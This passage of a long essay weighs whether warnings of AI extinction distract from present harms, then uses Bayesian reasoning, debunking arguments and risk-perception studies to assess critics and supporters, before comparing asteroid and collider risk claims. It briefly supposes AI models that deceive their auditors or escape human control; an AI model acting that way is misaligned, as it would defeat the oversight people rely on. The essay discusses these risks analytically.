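These experiments have two important limits. First, participants saw the headlines only once, while the critics complain about years of coverage, which could have effects that five headlines don't. Swedish research cited in *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found that when the news media covered an issue more, the public came to see it as more important over time. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of stories about AI and extinction, so five more may have made little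 difference. Second, a commenter on the essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* suggested that the result might hold only for people who know the subject superficially. Someone who becomes convinced that everyone may die within ten years could well lose interest in biased hiring software, but such people would be rare in a general sample.

The second limit is that participants didn't have to choose between risks when rating them. A participant can give both extinction and misinformation nine out of ten, but a charity can't give the same money to two projects. It also seems strange that participants thought existential risks, if they came about, would have roughly as much impact as immediate harms. Either they didn't take the catastrophe literally or the scale didn't go high enough to show the difference.

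*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* nevertheless cites the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

Extinction may not compete strongly for the public's concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children were the most effective. The test came before the events of 2026 put extinction on the evening news. But polls from that autumn don't suggest that extinction has displaced other concerns, since about as many Americans wanted the government to protect workers from AI as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

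### Press, money and laws

Bruinsma and colleagues looked for a shift in how the Swedish press discussed AI risk. They found 318 opinion pieces that mentioned AI between 2000 and October 2023, and kept the 74 that focused on it. Readers with doctorates in economics, computer science and political science sorted these by whether the main argument concerned a concrete risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk. From 2022 onwards, the emphasis moved towards concrete risks. Sweden in 2023 was a plausible place for talk of extinction to crowd out other concerns, because Max Tegmark, who initiated the pause letter, is Swedish and the national media sometimes call on him as an expert. But 74 articles is a small sample, and opinion pages may differ from news pages, where editors who want a striking headline have more reason to choose doomsday.

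Newspapers can also neglect AI's harms for reasons unrelated to talk of extinction. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a study finding that mainstream Canadian media were reluctant to cover AI controversies because of a general effort to promote the country's AI industry as a national imperative.

Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the safety side, made the broadest early comparison of policy, web searches, social-media followers and grants before and after the open letters of spring 2023. Häggström thinks the results point quite clearly to a substantial net gain for AI ethics during the rest of that year. Searches for the field's best-known researchers and organisations mostly held steady or increased. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33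 million over three years.

This is weak evidence about causes, as Häggström acknowledges. Interest in all AI topics grew after ChatGPT, and interest in AI ethics might have grown even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. In a statistical model that accounted for general interest in AI, searches about extinction had no clear effect on searches about most ethics topics, but they were associated with fewer searches about copyright and more about the Algorithmic Justice League. The model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely. Foundations also plan grants many months ahead, so the August grants are probably weak evidence about the effect of that spring's letters.

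Later funding shows a similar pattern. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on areas such as democracy, education and jobs. AI safety's largest donor is a couple whose fortune came from Facebook, and these foundations are not going to spend that money on alignment research. Because the two fields mostly depend on different donors, funding one does not usually reduce funding for the other.

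The trade-off between AI safety and global poverty relief is much clearer, because effective altruism funds both. Jecker and colleagues note that MacAskill concedes that longtermism favours moving resources from present concerns, such as global poverty, to preventing existential risk. They also quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked why anyone would buy anti-malarial nets when there is a robot apocalypse to stop. Someone who thinks the apocalypse is likely could reply that stopping it should come first. But if money has moved away from people who are suffering now, those most likely to have lost it are children at risk of malaria, not defendants with unfair risk scores.

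It is harder to judge whether talk of extinction has drawn researchers away from present harms. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers overtook ethics papers at leading conferences in 2025, but barely 1% of the safety papers were about catastrophe, so the shift doesn't show that work on catastrophe is crowding out ethics. Talk of extinction may have made "safety" a fashionable label, and some researchers may have chosen it over ethics for that reason, but nobody seems to have asked researchers whether they did.

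Lawmakers have kept working on present harms. In May 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That September, California's governor signed SB 53, the state's law on catastrophic risk, and about two weeks later he signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. Colorado's legislature did vote in 2025 to postpone its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, but it did so after businesses complained about the burden of complying, not because legislators were focused on superintelligence.

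The strongest evidence that talk of extinction distracts governments probably comes from Britain. Three of the four discussions of risk at its 2023 AI Safety Summit concerned severe dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and only one concerned effects on society such as threats to democracy and human rights. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with the effects on society. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, and compare it to a climate summit that concentrates on global warming instead of local air pollution. The choice is reasonable if the other bodies then do the work, but a prime minister's time is limited, and other bodies rarely get as much of it as the summit did.

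### Testing the argument's premises

Swoboda and colleagues have tried to set out the distraction argument step by step. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and campaigns on existential risk, so the paper isn't a neutral verdict. Its reasoning is easy to check, however. They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment in AI; it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation; it leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks; and it leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.
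2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and could also explain why more people began to worry about extinction. More investment might also pay for work on present harms.

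Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and others signed the best-known statement on extinction alongside AI executives, and that executives in other industries have long dominated policy discussions about their products. This gives good reason to doubt that talk of extinction gave AI executives their power. But it is weak evidence that they don't dominate policy discussions, because far more people can sign a statement than can get a meeting with a minister.

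Swoboda and colleagues base their case against the claim about corporate framing on two anecdotes. Google's chief executive called biased output from its image generator unacceptable, and whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. A company could do both and still prefer to talk about the distant future at conferences. Swoboda and colleagues accept that such framing could cause some distraction if it was abstract, concerned only systems that don't exist, and played down present harms.

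Some of their evidence on legislation is now out of date. They cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as more extreme dangers, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. They also note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. He has since signed SB 53, a bill on catastrophic risk, so he no longer illustrates politicians rejecting such bills, but he still shows that a politician can handle both subjects.

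The second premise fails most clearly, because attention to present harms could still increase even if all four effects are real. The claim that extinction talk drives investment has little support, but nobody has shown that it is false. The claims about executives and corporate framing are mostly untested. Particular trade-offs remain possible, as Swoboda and colleagues concede. For example, a regulator worried about bias might fund cleaning up training data, while one worried about extinction might think this useless.

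Even if this version of the argument fails, talk of extinction could still draw attention away from present harms in ways that the premises leave out. A graduate student who goes into AI safety can't spend the same years on AI ethics, and a congressional aide who reads about superintelligence all week has less time for tenant-screening software. We would need records of careers and working hours to find out how much this matters.

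Some defenders say the two causes help each other. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to the Nature editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them, though he accepted that there are questions about how to divide resources. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that addressing AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. For instance, a rule that makes companies let outsiders inspect their models would help auditors look for both racial bias and signs of deception. But the overlap is partial, since some measures, such as a ban on emotion-recognition software in schools, do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

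Calling something a distraction also assumes that it deserves less attention than it gets. If the chance of extinction from AI is negligible, money spent on reducing it is wasted, even if none of that money would have gone to AI ethics. If the chance is 5%, diverting some attention would be justified. Critics and defenders who disagree about the size of the risk will therefore disagree about whether the same article or grant is a distraction, and better data on grants won't resolve that disagreement.

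### Who answers for the harm

A more careful criticism is about what people ask for once they are paying attention. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, makes it in the position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to treating superintelligence as inevitable. They argue that the question then becomes how to align it with human values, and citizens no longer get to ask which systems they want, who should build them and under what constraints.

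Talk of extinction could weaken accountability even if people read just as much about present harms. Suppose a bank's software refuses loans to people from certain neighbourhoods. To hold the bank responsible, an applicant needs to know that software made the decision, get an explanation, and have somewhere to complain. If people think of AI mainly as a force that might escape everyone's control, they may ask for more research on controlling it, which wouldn't help the applicant. Loi and colleagues add that this framing suits companies, which can look responsible by funding research on a disaster that costs them nothing today.

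They also think longtermists can't give present harms comparable weight without abandoning their method. As they put it, "one framework is designed to override the other". This is true of longtermists who act on tiny probabilities of enormous losses, but anyone who thinks extinction is reasonably likely will expect a very large loss even without counting future people. The better reply is that the next dollar should go where it will do the most good, which may not be the problem with the most at stake. If enforcing discrimination law would certainly help thousands of people and another alignment grant would achieve nothing, someone who fears extinction should still fund the enforcement.

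Some of their evidence only weakly supports their argument. To show how resources are allocated, they cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, but the figure comes from a 2023 source and they give no comparable total for AI ethics. They also mention that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI. This shows that the funder had access, but not that the access changed the agenda. Only one of the nine forums was devoted to doomsday scenarios, and the others covered subjects including jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

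Their point about inevitability is a fair criticism of many AI companies, but not of people who want a pause or a ban, since they are asking the same question that AlgorithmWatch wants citizens to ask. Fear of catastrophe has also led to some accountability, through the duties that SB 53 places on developers.

The companies' own safety frameworks are better evidence for AlgorithmWatch's view, since Silva and Oduro found that most of them contain no trigger for racial discrimination. These frameworks might not exist without the fear of catastrophe, so the people who suffer discrimination may not have lost any protection. But a company can now follow its framework fully, release a model that discriminates, and truthfully tell a regulator that the model passed every test.

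## What do a claim's supporters tell us about its truth?

Most of the elite objection is about who works on existential risk, what they value, who pays them and what they gain. Parts of it hold up well, since the people who built the field are mostly men from famous universities and much of its money comes from a few technology fortunes. If a reader accepts all this but has no view of her own about AI, should she now think extinction is less likely, and if so, by how much?

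### Bulverism

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false from its origin alone. According to Amia Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), the philosophers Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen coined the term in 1934. Four years later, Hans Reichenbach published a book that warned against confusing a theory's origin with its justification. He seems to have had a personal reason. The Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his, and he wrote the book in Istanbul after they had driven him from his post in Berlin.

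C. S. Lewis called one version of the fallacy "Bulverism" in an essay of the same name, which Lewisiana, a reference site on his work, dates to 1941. He named it after Ezekiel Bulver, a thinker he invented. In the version retold in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), young Ezekiel hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh, you say that because you are a man." The boy realises that "refutation is no necessary part of argument". He can assume that his opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining the error.

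In Lewis's example, the father is right about triangles even if his wife is right that he lectures her on geometry because he is a man. Lewis's rule was that you have to show that someone is wrong before you explain how he came to be wrong. "You only worry about AI because you're a rich white man in tech" breaks this rule if the speaker has no other reason to think the worry mistaken. So does "you only dismiss it because you resent people in tech".

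Ezekiel, though, could have checked his father's claim with three sticks. Nobody can check a forecast about superintelligence that way, so most people who hear one have to decide how much to trust the forecaster.

### When origins matter

A debunking argument concludes that a belief is unjustified because what produced it does not track the truth. It avoids the genetic fallacy because it doesn't conclude that the belief is false. Srinivasan's oldest example comes from the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who said that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. The gods might still look human, but if the Greeks would have pictured them that way whatever they were like, the pictures give us no reason to think they do.

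The elite objection includes a version of this argument. For example, a clever young man moves to the San Francisco Bay Area, makes friends who are afraid of AI, and a year later is afraid of it too. If he would have picked up the fear whether or not AI was dangerous, his fear is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

Srinivasan is critical of longtermism, but she doubts that arguments like this work as well as they seem to. She thinks the best way to defend them is to appeal to the principle that knowledge requires a safe method, meaning one that couldn't easily have led to a false belief. Someone who reads the time off a stopped clock when it happens to be right forms a true belief by an unsafe method.

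It is hard to say what a person's method was. In her example, a critic tells a feminist that she holds her views because of a left-wing education and would have held others if she had gone to a different school. The feminist answers that her method was to reflect on women's experiences, not to believe whatever her teachers told her. The critic says that she is assuming feminism is true when she calls this a better method, but he is assuming it is false when he calls her method indoctrination. Similarly, the young man in San Francisco will say that he read the arguments and found them convincing, and his critic will say that he copied his friends. It is hard to choose between these descriptions without asking whether the arguments are any good, which is the question the debunking argument was supposed to let us skip.

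This may be too pessimistic. A method can have a track record on questions with known answers, and a group whose members merely copy each other's opinions is unlikely to forecast well. So The Economist's claim that effective altruists repeatedly predicted AI's rapid progress is relevant, if true. But success at predicting progress is weaker evidence of skill at predicting catastrophe.

Debunking arguments can also undermine themselves. Srinivasan remarks that people are much more likely to accept the safety principle if they trained in philosophy at Oxford in recent years. If coming from a particular social setting were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit the safety principle too, along with the beliefs that critics of the risk communities picked up in their university departments.

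Anyone who keeps a belief after learning where it came from has to suppose that their background was a lucky one. This needn't be arrogant. We are lucky to live after Darwin. William Paley died before Darwin was born, and he thought the same animals we see must have had a designer. But we can be fairly confident that Paley would have changed his mind if he had seen the evidence, whereas a Christian has much less reason to expect that more evidence would convert a Hindu. People who fear AI need their case to be like Darwin's. If it is, outsiders with no ties to the movement should grow more worried as the evidence comes in. The surveys of AI researchers are mildly encouraging for them, though far from conclusive.

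Srinivasan also thinks an idea's history can tell us about more than its truth. Following Nietzsche and Foucault, she asks what an idea does in the world and whose power it supports. The historian Samuel Moyn, for instance, argues that talk of human rights helped to legitimise Western interventions after the colonial era. He could be right about this and torture would still be wrong. Many complaints about the risk communities make more sense when we read them this way. Warnings of extinction might give too much influence to a few companies and experts, which would be a good reason to object to how people use the warnings, even if the danger is real.

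### What a discounted warning is worth

When people discuss whether to believe the experts, they usually mean testimony, which means taking someone's word for something. We can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much a suspicion of bias should matter. The numbers here are invented.

A reader starts out thinking that there is a 5% chance that some technology will cause a catastrophe. A group of experts then says that it will. Suppose they had an 80% chance of saying so if it was true, and a 20% chance if it was false. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 50 would be true and 950 false. The experts would endorse 40 of the true ones and 190 of the false ones, so 40 of the 230 claims they endorsed would be true:

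$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.04}{0.23} \approx 17\%$$

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4.

Now a critic points out that these experts all know one another, depend on the same donor and would lose their jobs if the danger went away. The reader decides that they had a 70% chance of endorsing the claim even if it was false. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.14, and her answer becomes

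$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.04}{0.705} \approx 5.7\%$$

The critic has removed nearly everything that the experts' endorsement had added, so the reader is back at roughly her original 5%, not at zero. If the experts were equally likely to endorse the claim whether it was true or false, she would be at exactly 5%. To push her below that, the critic would have to show that the experts are *more* likely to endorse a claim when it is false. This can be true of some sources, such as a tabloid editor who prints only the predictions that serious forecasters have rejected. But being rich, male or a graduate of Oxford doesn't make someone more likely to endorse false claims than true ones.

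So a critic who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million has to get that figure from somewhere else, such as an argument about what machines can do. Two people who trust Anthropic's staff equally can still disagree enormously about the chance of catastrophe if they start from different estimates. Someone who starts at one in a million, and trusts the experts as much as the reader did at first, will move only to about four in a million.

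How much the reader discounts the testimony matters too. If she thinks the experts had a 30% chance of endorsing a false claim, she ends up about 12% confident in the claim. Critics often show that the experts have some reason to be biased and then treat their testimony as worthless, but showing that it is worthless takes a much stronger argument.

People can endorse a false claim because they are mistaken or because they are lying. Evidence of sincerity, such as Jacob Coxon's decision to give up his Anthropic shares, makes lying less likely but doesn't rule out a mistake, so some reason to discount the endorsement remains.

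### Arguments the reader has checked

Our reader could also look at the argument herself. In the short version given by Häggström, the mathematician who sides mainly with AI safety, it is possible to build a machine vastly better than people at the skills needed to take over the world, and this could happen fairly soon. The machine's goals may conflict with ours unless its builders take great care over them. He argues that such a machine is possible because evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search, and it would be bizarre if that search had found the best possible brain.

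That reason would be just as good if it came from a tobacco lobbyist. The reader can examine it, look for replies and judge how strong it is. If she thinks she would be three times as likely to find a case this strong if the danger were real as if it weren't, her estimate of the probability that it is real rises from 5% to about 14%. Later learning that everyone who makes the argument went to the same university gives her no reason to change that estimate, because she never relied on their word.

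Then she hears that a hundred researchers are also worried. Their agreement should move her further only if it gives her new evidence, such as that better-qualified people have looked for a flaw in the argument and failed to find one, or that they have seen experiments she hasn't. If they are worried only because of the argument she has just examined, multiplying again by 4, the likelihood ratio she first gave to expert testimony, would take her to about 39% by counting the same argument twice. If their agreement does give her new evidence, she is trusting them again, and any reasons for discounting their word apply to the further increase.

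A critic has one good way to use the elite objection against arguments she has checked. She can ask who has had the time and money to look for arguments on the other side, because she can only check the arguments she hears. A community that has spent twenty years looking for ways AI could go wrong, and very little time looking for reasons why it won't, could give her ten sound arguments that together mislead her, as an honest prosecutor might mislead a jury that never heard from the defence.

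### Ten voices or one

Suppose that ten people each have a 60% chance of calling a claim true if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so none of them is very reliable. If they judge independently and all ten say it is true, their ratios multiply:

$$1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

This raises the reader's probability from 5% to about 75%. But if one person made up his mind and the other nine copied him, the ten endorsements together multiply the odds by only 1.5, which raises her probability from 5% to about 7%. Endorsements are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one person's verdict doesn't help us predict anyone else's.

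The assumption of independence matters even more for large groups. Suppose 1,500 researchers each have a likelihood ratio of just 1.01, which is barely better than tossing a coin. If they were independent and all agreed, their combined ratio would be about three million, and we would have to believe almost anything they told us. We shouldn't, because people in the same profession have read many of the same papers and share many of the same blind spots.

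Real communities fall between the extremes. If the ten people belong to three circles of friends, and everyone in each circle copies one member, the ratio is about 3.4 and the reader ends up giving the claim a 15% probability.

Agreement among a claim's supporters is weaker evidence if one mistake could have misled them all, and their demographics are only a rough guide to whether it could. Ten men from Oxford might each have run a different experiment, while ten women from ten countries might all have read the same book. There is some reason to worry about shared reading in the risk communities. Häggström advises newcomers to begin with either Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, both of which appeared before ChatGPT. They may be good books, but if thousands of people learned the subject from them, any error in them has probably spread widely. The same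 applies to critics, so ten columnists who took the idea of TESCREAL from the same paper should count as closer to one independent critic than to ten.

### What a narrow group misses

Apart from the problem of copying, some considerations may never occur to anyone in a narrow group. Standpoint theory holds that social position affects what people can readily know, and that people in marginalised positions can notice what those in dominant ones miss. Srinivasan gives the examples of black women, whose subjugation allows them to notice things about race and gender that others tend to overlook, and of the worker who sees exploitation where his employer sees a free exchange. The employer doesn't need to notice the exploitation. Similarly, someone who cleans an office at night may know which fire doors don't open, while the owner has never had to find out.

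The strongest case for applying this to existential risk is that readers can't weigh an argument that nobody has made. People who have lived through the collapse of a government, or had a hazardous industry forced upon their town, may know ways for a safety plan to fail that wouldn't occur to a philosopher in Oxford, and may think of different remedies. Häggström gives an apparently unintended example. He says that until about 2022, talk of slowing down AI was more or less taboo in AI safety because people were afraid of looking like Luddites. Someone with no career hopes or friends in the technology industry would have found it much easier to ask why anyone had to build AI.

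One objection is that an advantage like this comes from experience, and nobody has experienced superintelligence or extinction. A tenant in Lagos knows more than a Californian engineer about living with power cuts, but not about whether a neural network has goals. A standpoint theorist can reply that the risk of an AI disaster also depends on how carefully companies act and how regulators respond to complaints, and that people who have been harmed by careless companies and ignored by regulators know a good deal about this. That seems right, but it limits the advantage to the social part of the problem.

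It is also hard to tell whether people who perceive a risk differently perceive it more accurately. *Racial Differences in Perceptions of Air Pollution Health Risk*, a study of the Houston area, found that black residents thought local air pollution more dangerous to their health than white residents did, even after accounting for estimated exposure to industrial and traffic pollution. Black residents may have noticed leaks and illnesses that the estimates missed, or a history of bad treatment may have led them to expect the worst even where the air was no worse. We can't tell which from the survey alone, without further measurements.

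A related objection is that we must already know a fair amount about a subject to tell whose position gives insight into it. Srinivasan suggests that the trouble with believing your own background to be lucky may be that the wrong people tend to believe it. But people with different politics will disagree about who the wrong people are. A field doesn't have to resolve this before it recruits more widely. Newcomers may suggest hypotheses that its current members wouldn't have thought of, and the field can test these like any others.

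### The white male effect

The best-known psychological finding on how social position affects people's sense of danger fits poorly with the elite objection. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reported on a telephone survey in which 1,512 Americans rated the health risks of 25 hazards, ranging from nuclear power to suntanning. White men gave distinctly lower ratings than everyone else. White women rated all 25 hazards higher than white men did, but nonwhite men and women differed significantly only on stress. The survey had barely 200 nonwhite respondents, so smaller differences would have been hard to detect. Still, if biology made women more fearful, the gap should have appeared among nonwhite respondents too.

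A minority of the white men accounted for the difference. Flynn and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring white men one by one until the rest matched everybody else, by which point they had removed 246 of the 616. This procedure would produce such a group from any population with a low average, so it doesn't show that the 246 they removed were a distinct type. But these men were richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents, and their attitudes were very unlike those of longtermists. Of the 246, 48% trusted government and industry to manage technology's risks, compared with 31% of the others, and almost two-thirds thought that future generations could take care of themselves when facing the risks of today's technologies.

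Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may see less risk in the world because they create, control and benefit from so much of it, though they said their data couldn't fully test this. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005), in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, proposed a different explanation after surveying 1,844 Americans. They found that the effect came mainly from white men who favoured hierarchy over equality and self-reliance over mutual support, an outlook that nearly half of white men held. Among people with that outlook, white men's average score for environmental risk was 2.61 and white women's was 2.90. Among people who favoured equality and mutual support, white men scored 3.23, which wasn't significantly different from black men's 3.38.

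Kahan and colleagues think people dismiss a danger when the warning threatens something that gives them status. Hierarchical men get status from industry, so they doubt that industry is poisoning people. But the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2012) says we should expect the same men to worry that high taxes on business harm society. It argues that men seem more tolerant of risk only because of the risks researchers choose to ask about.

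Later studies show that the effect is real but not universal. *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000) reported a new national survey in which white men in the United States again differed from other groups. In Sweden, Olofsson and Öhman (2015) found that gender mattered less than in the American studies, and that men rated some kinds of risk higher than women did.

It carries over to AI only in part. Caltech's *New Study Examines Gender Differences in Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Risk* describes a January 2026 study that used survey data from about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada and found women more sceptical of AI than men. One of the researchers told Northeastern University (2026) that the gap in support disappeared when women were certain about AI's effects on employment, which suggests that they disliked the uncertainty. The difference is small for fear of a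 machine revolt, the closest measure to fear of extinction. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* reports an average score of 3.10 for women and 2.95 for men. The racial difference may even be reversed. *From tools to thieves* (2025) reports that nonwhite participants, and black participants in particular, trusted AI more than white participants did. None of these studies asked people how likely AI was to kill everyone.

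The men who worry about AI are probably not the ones who were relaxed about hazards such as nuclear waste. Most effective altruists place themselves on the left, and Kahan and colleagues found little sign that white men who favoured equality and mutual support underrated hazards. A defender would therefore be too quick to argue that, since affluent white men tend to underrate hazards, we should pay extra attention when they warn of extinction.

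Kahan and colleagues' explanation also makes opposite predictions about people with similar backgrounds. A chief executive whose status comes from building AI would play down the danger, while a researcher whose status comes from having warned about it would play it up, even if both were rich white men from the same university. A critic who says that privilege has biased someone therefore needs to identify what gives that person status before checking what they believe.

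The white male effect lends some support to Kate Crawford's original complaint, which was about how risks are ranked. Suppose two men both rate the danger from AI at five out of ten. One lives beside a refinery and rates pollution at seven. The other lives far from any refinery and rates it at three. Only the second man will say that AI is the bigger problem. He ranks it higher because he has underrated pollution, or perhaps because he has overlooked other people's exposure to it, and not because he has exaggerated the danger from AI.

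### Turning the test on the critics

If it is fair to ask what leads people to believe a claim, it is also fair to ask what leads others to reject it. In what he calls the most speculative part of his essay, Häggström offers three guesses about why many AI ethicists dismiss the risk of extinction. The first is that they have a habit of beginning talks by dismissing science fiction, sometimes with a joke about the *Terminator* films. Häggström says they may have meant only to sound sensible, but people who repeat a joke often enough can come to believe it.

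Häggström's second guess is that many AI ethicists may, for political reasons, be too ready to accept weak evidence against existential risk from AI. They see society's problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups, and a disaster that kills everyone equally doesn't fit this picture. He also mentions a report that a few AI professionals think the world would at least be fairer if AI killed everyone. But those people presumably believe that AI could do it, so their view doesn't help explain why others think it can't.

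His third guess is that his own side is partly to blame. People in AI safety have often argued from the interests of generations thousands or millions of years away, which may have led ethicists to think the matter isn't urgent. He still thinks the longtermist argument is sound, but he now finds it simpler to say that we and the people we love could die within years.

Häggström follows Lewis's rule, because he sets out the case for the risk before he speculates about anyone's motives. He turns to psychology because, he says, AI ethicists rarely explain what is wrong with the case, and the explanations they do give tend to fail. However, the example he calls typical is a panel debate he took part in. Some critics do give reasons, such as the complaint that nobody has evidence for the probabilities, and others may think that people who predict the end of the world should have to prove it. His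 account of habit also depends on the dismissals being mistaken, since the joke about *The Terminator* would be a fair summary if the risk were negligible.

The same arithmetic applies to critics. Suppose the reader is at 5% again, and a group of AI ethicists tells her that the danger is imaginary. If they had an 80% chance of saying this if the danger was imaginary and a 20% chance if it was real, she should lower her estimate to about 1.3%. If Häggström persuades her that habit and politics gave them a 70% chance of saying it even if the danger was real, she should lower her estimate only to about 4.4%. Their dismissal is then very weak evidence against the danger, but it still isn't evidence that the danger is real.

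## Which risk claims does the objection weaken most?

People who distrust a claim's supporters have less reason to doubt the claim if they can check it themselves. The elite objection therefore does little to weaken claims where outsiders can count the hazards, repeat the calculation or observe the event, but it weakens a claim a lot if they have to accept somebody's judgement. Most claims about existential risk rest partly on evidence that outsiders can check and partly on judgement. Asteroid impacts, collider accidents, engineered pandemics and loss of control over AI are useful to compare because claims about them depend on judgement to very different degrees.

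### Asteroids

Astronomers are mostly men with doctorates, and those who look for dangerous asteroids may get more money when the public fears an impact. This hardly weakens their claims, because other people with telescopes can see the asteroids too.

An asteroid more than a kilometre across could cause a global catastrophe. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) reports that astronomers have found more than 95% of near-Earth asteroids that large, but only about 40% of those between 140 metres and a kilometre. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) gives 90–95% for the large ones, and *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) cites an estimate of 88%. The figures differ because astronomers have to infer how many asteroids they have missed, but the catalogue, the orbits and the methods are public.

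Students can do the calculation. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, describe how six undergraduates worked out the impact rate as a semester's project. They used published code to generate five million simulated asteroids of at least 140 metres, and a public NASA service to follow each one for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which gives a rate per asteroid of

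$$\frac{3}{5{,}000{,}000 \times 150} = 4 \times 10^{-9} \text{ per year.}$$

Multiplying by the roughly 22,800 such asteroids thought to exist gives about one impact every 11,000 years. This estimate rests on only three hits, and one more or one fewer would have changed it by a third. But it is within a factor of two of an estimate from 1958, when astronomers knew of far fewer asteroids.

An impact of that size would devastate a region without threatening humanity. The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres across, and astronomers put the chance of another that large hitting Earth at around one in a hundred million per year.

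Astronomers have also shown that they will withdraw a warning when new observations rule it out. In early 2025 they gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 as much as a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 (Strickland 2026, *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*). More observations soon ruled that out, but left a chance of about 4% that it would hit the Moon. In February 2026, observations with the James Webb Space Telescope ruled that out too, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. Anyone who suspected the astronomers of exaggerating could check their warnings against these later measurements.

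### Colliders

With particle colliders, the experts offering reassurance were the ones who had something to gain. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it consumed the planet. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza and colleagues examined this and other scenarios and saw no reason to delay. A second group, associated with the European laboratory CERN, agreed.

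Both groups relied partly on the fact that similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years. Cosmic rays hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with more energy than any collider can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues later made the same argument about CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). They estimated that more than $3 \times 10^{22}$ cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have struck the Earth since it formed. Physicists expected about $10^{17}$ collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so the Earth has survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes.

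CERN commissioned that review, and four of its five authors worked there, but an outsider can look up how often cosmic rays arrive and do the multiplication. The comparison has a gap, because anything a cosmic ray creates flies off at enormous speed, while the product of a head-on collision might be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. Ellis and colleagues address this by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which have also survived, though they are dense enough to stop even fast black holes with no electric charge.

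The physicists were less reliable when they decided how much risk was acceptable. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper he first circulated in 2000, looked at what the two RHIC groups had called safe. Kent is a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, and he didn't dispute their theoretical reasons for thinking strangelets wouldn't form. But both groups had also suggested that the evidence from cosmic rays was reassuring enough by itself. The CERN group's main result was that the chance of destroying the Earth over RHIC's ten years was below $2 \times 10^{-8}$. With six billion people alive, that limit allows for

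$$6 \times 10^{9} \times 2 \times 10^{-8} = 120$$

expected deaths. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. The Brookhaven group's most cautious assumptions allowed for 60,000. In its first draft, where the corresponding limit was ten times weaker, the group had said that this left "a comfortable margin of error".

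These are upper limits, not estimates, and Kent accepts that the true risk may be exactly zero. The Brookhaven group withdrew the claim after he criticised it, and relied on its theoretical arguments instead. As Kent understood it, the US government had already approved the experiment, partly because of the original version. The leader of the CERN panel told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

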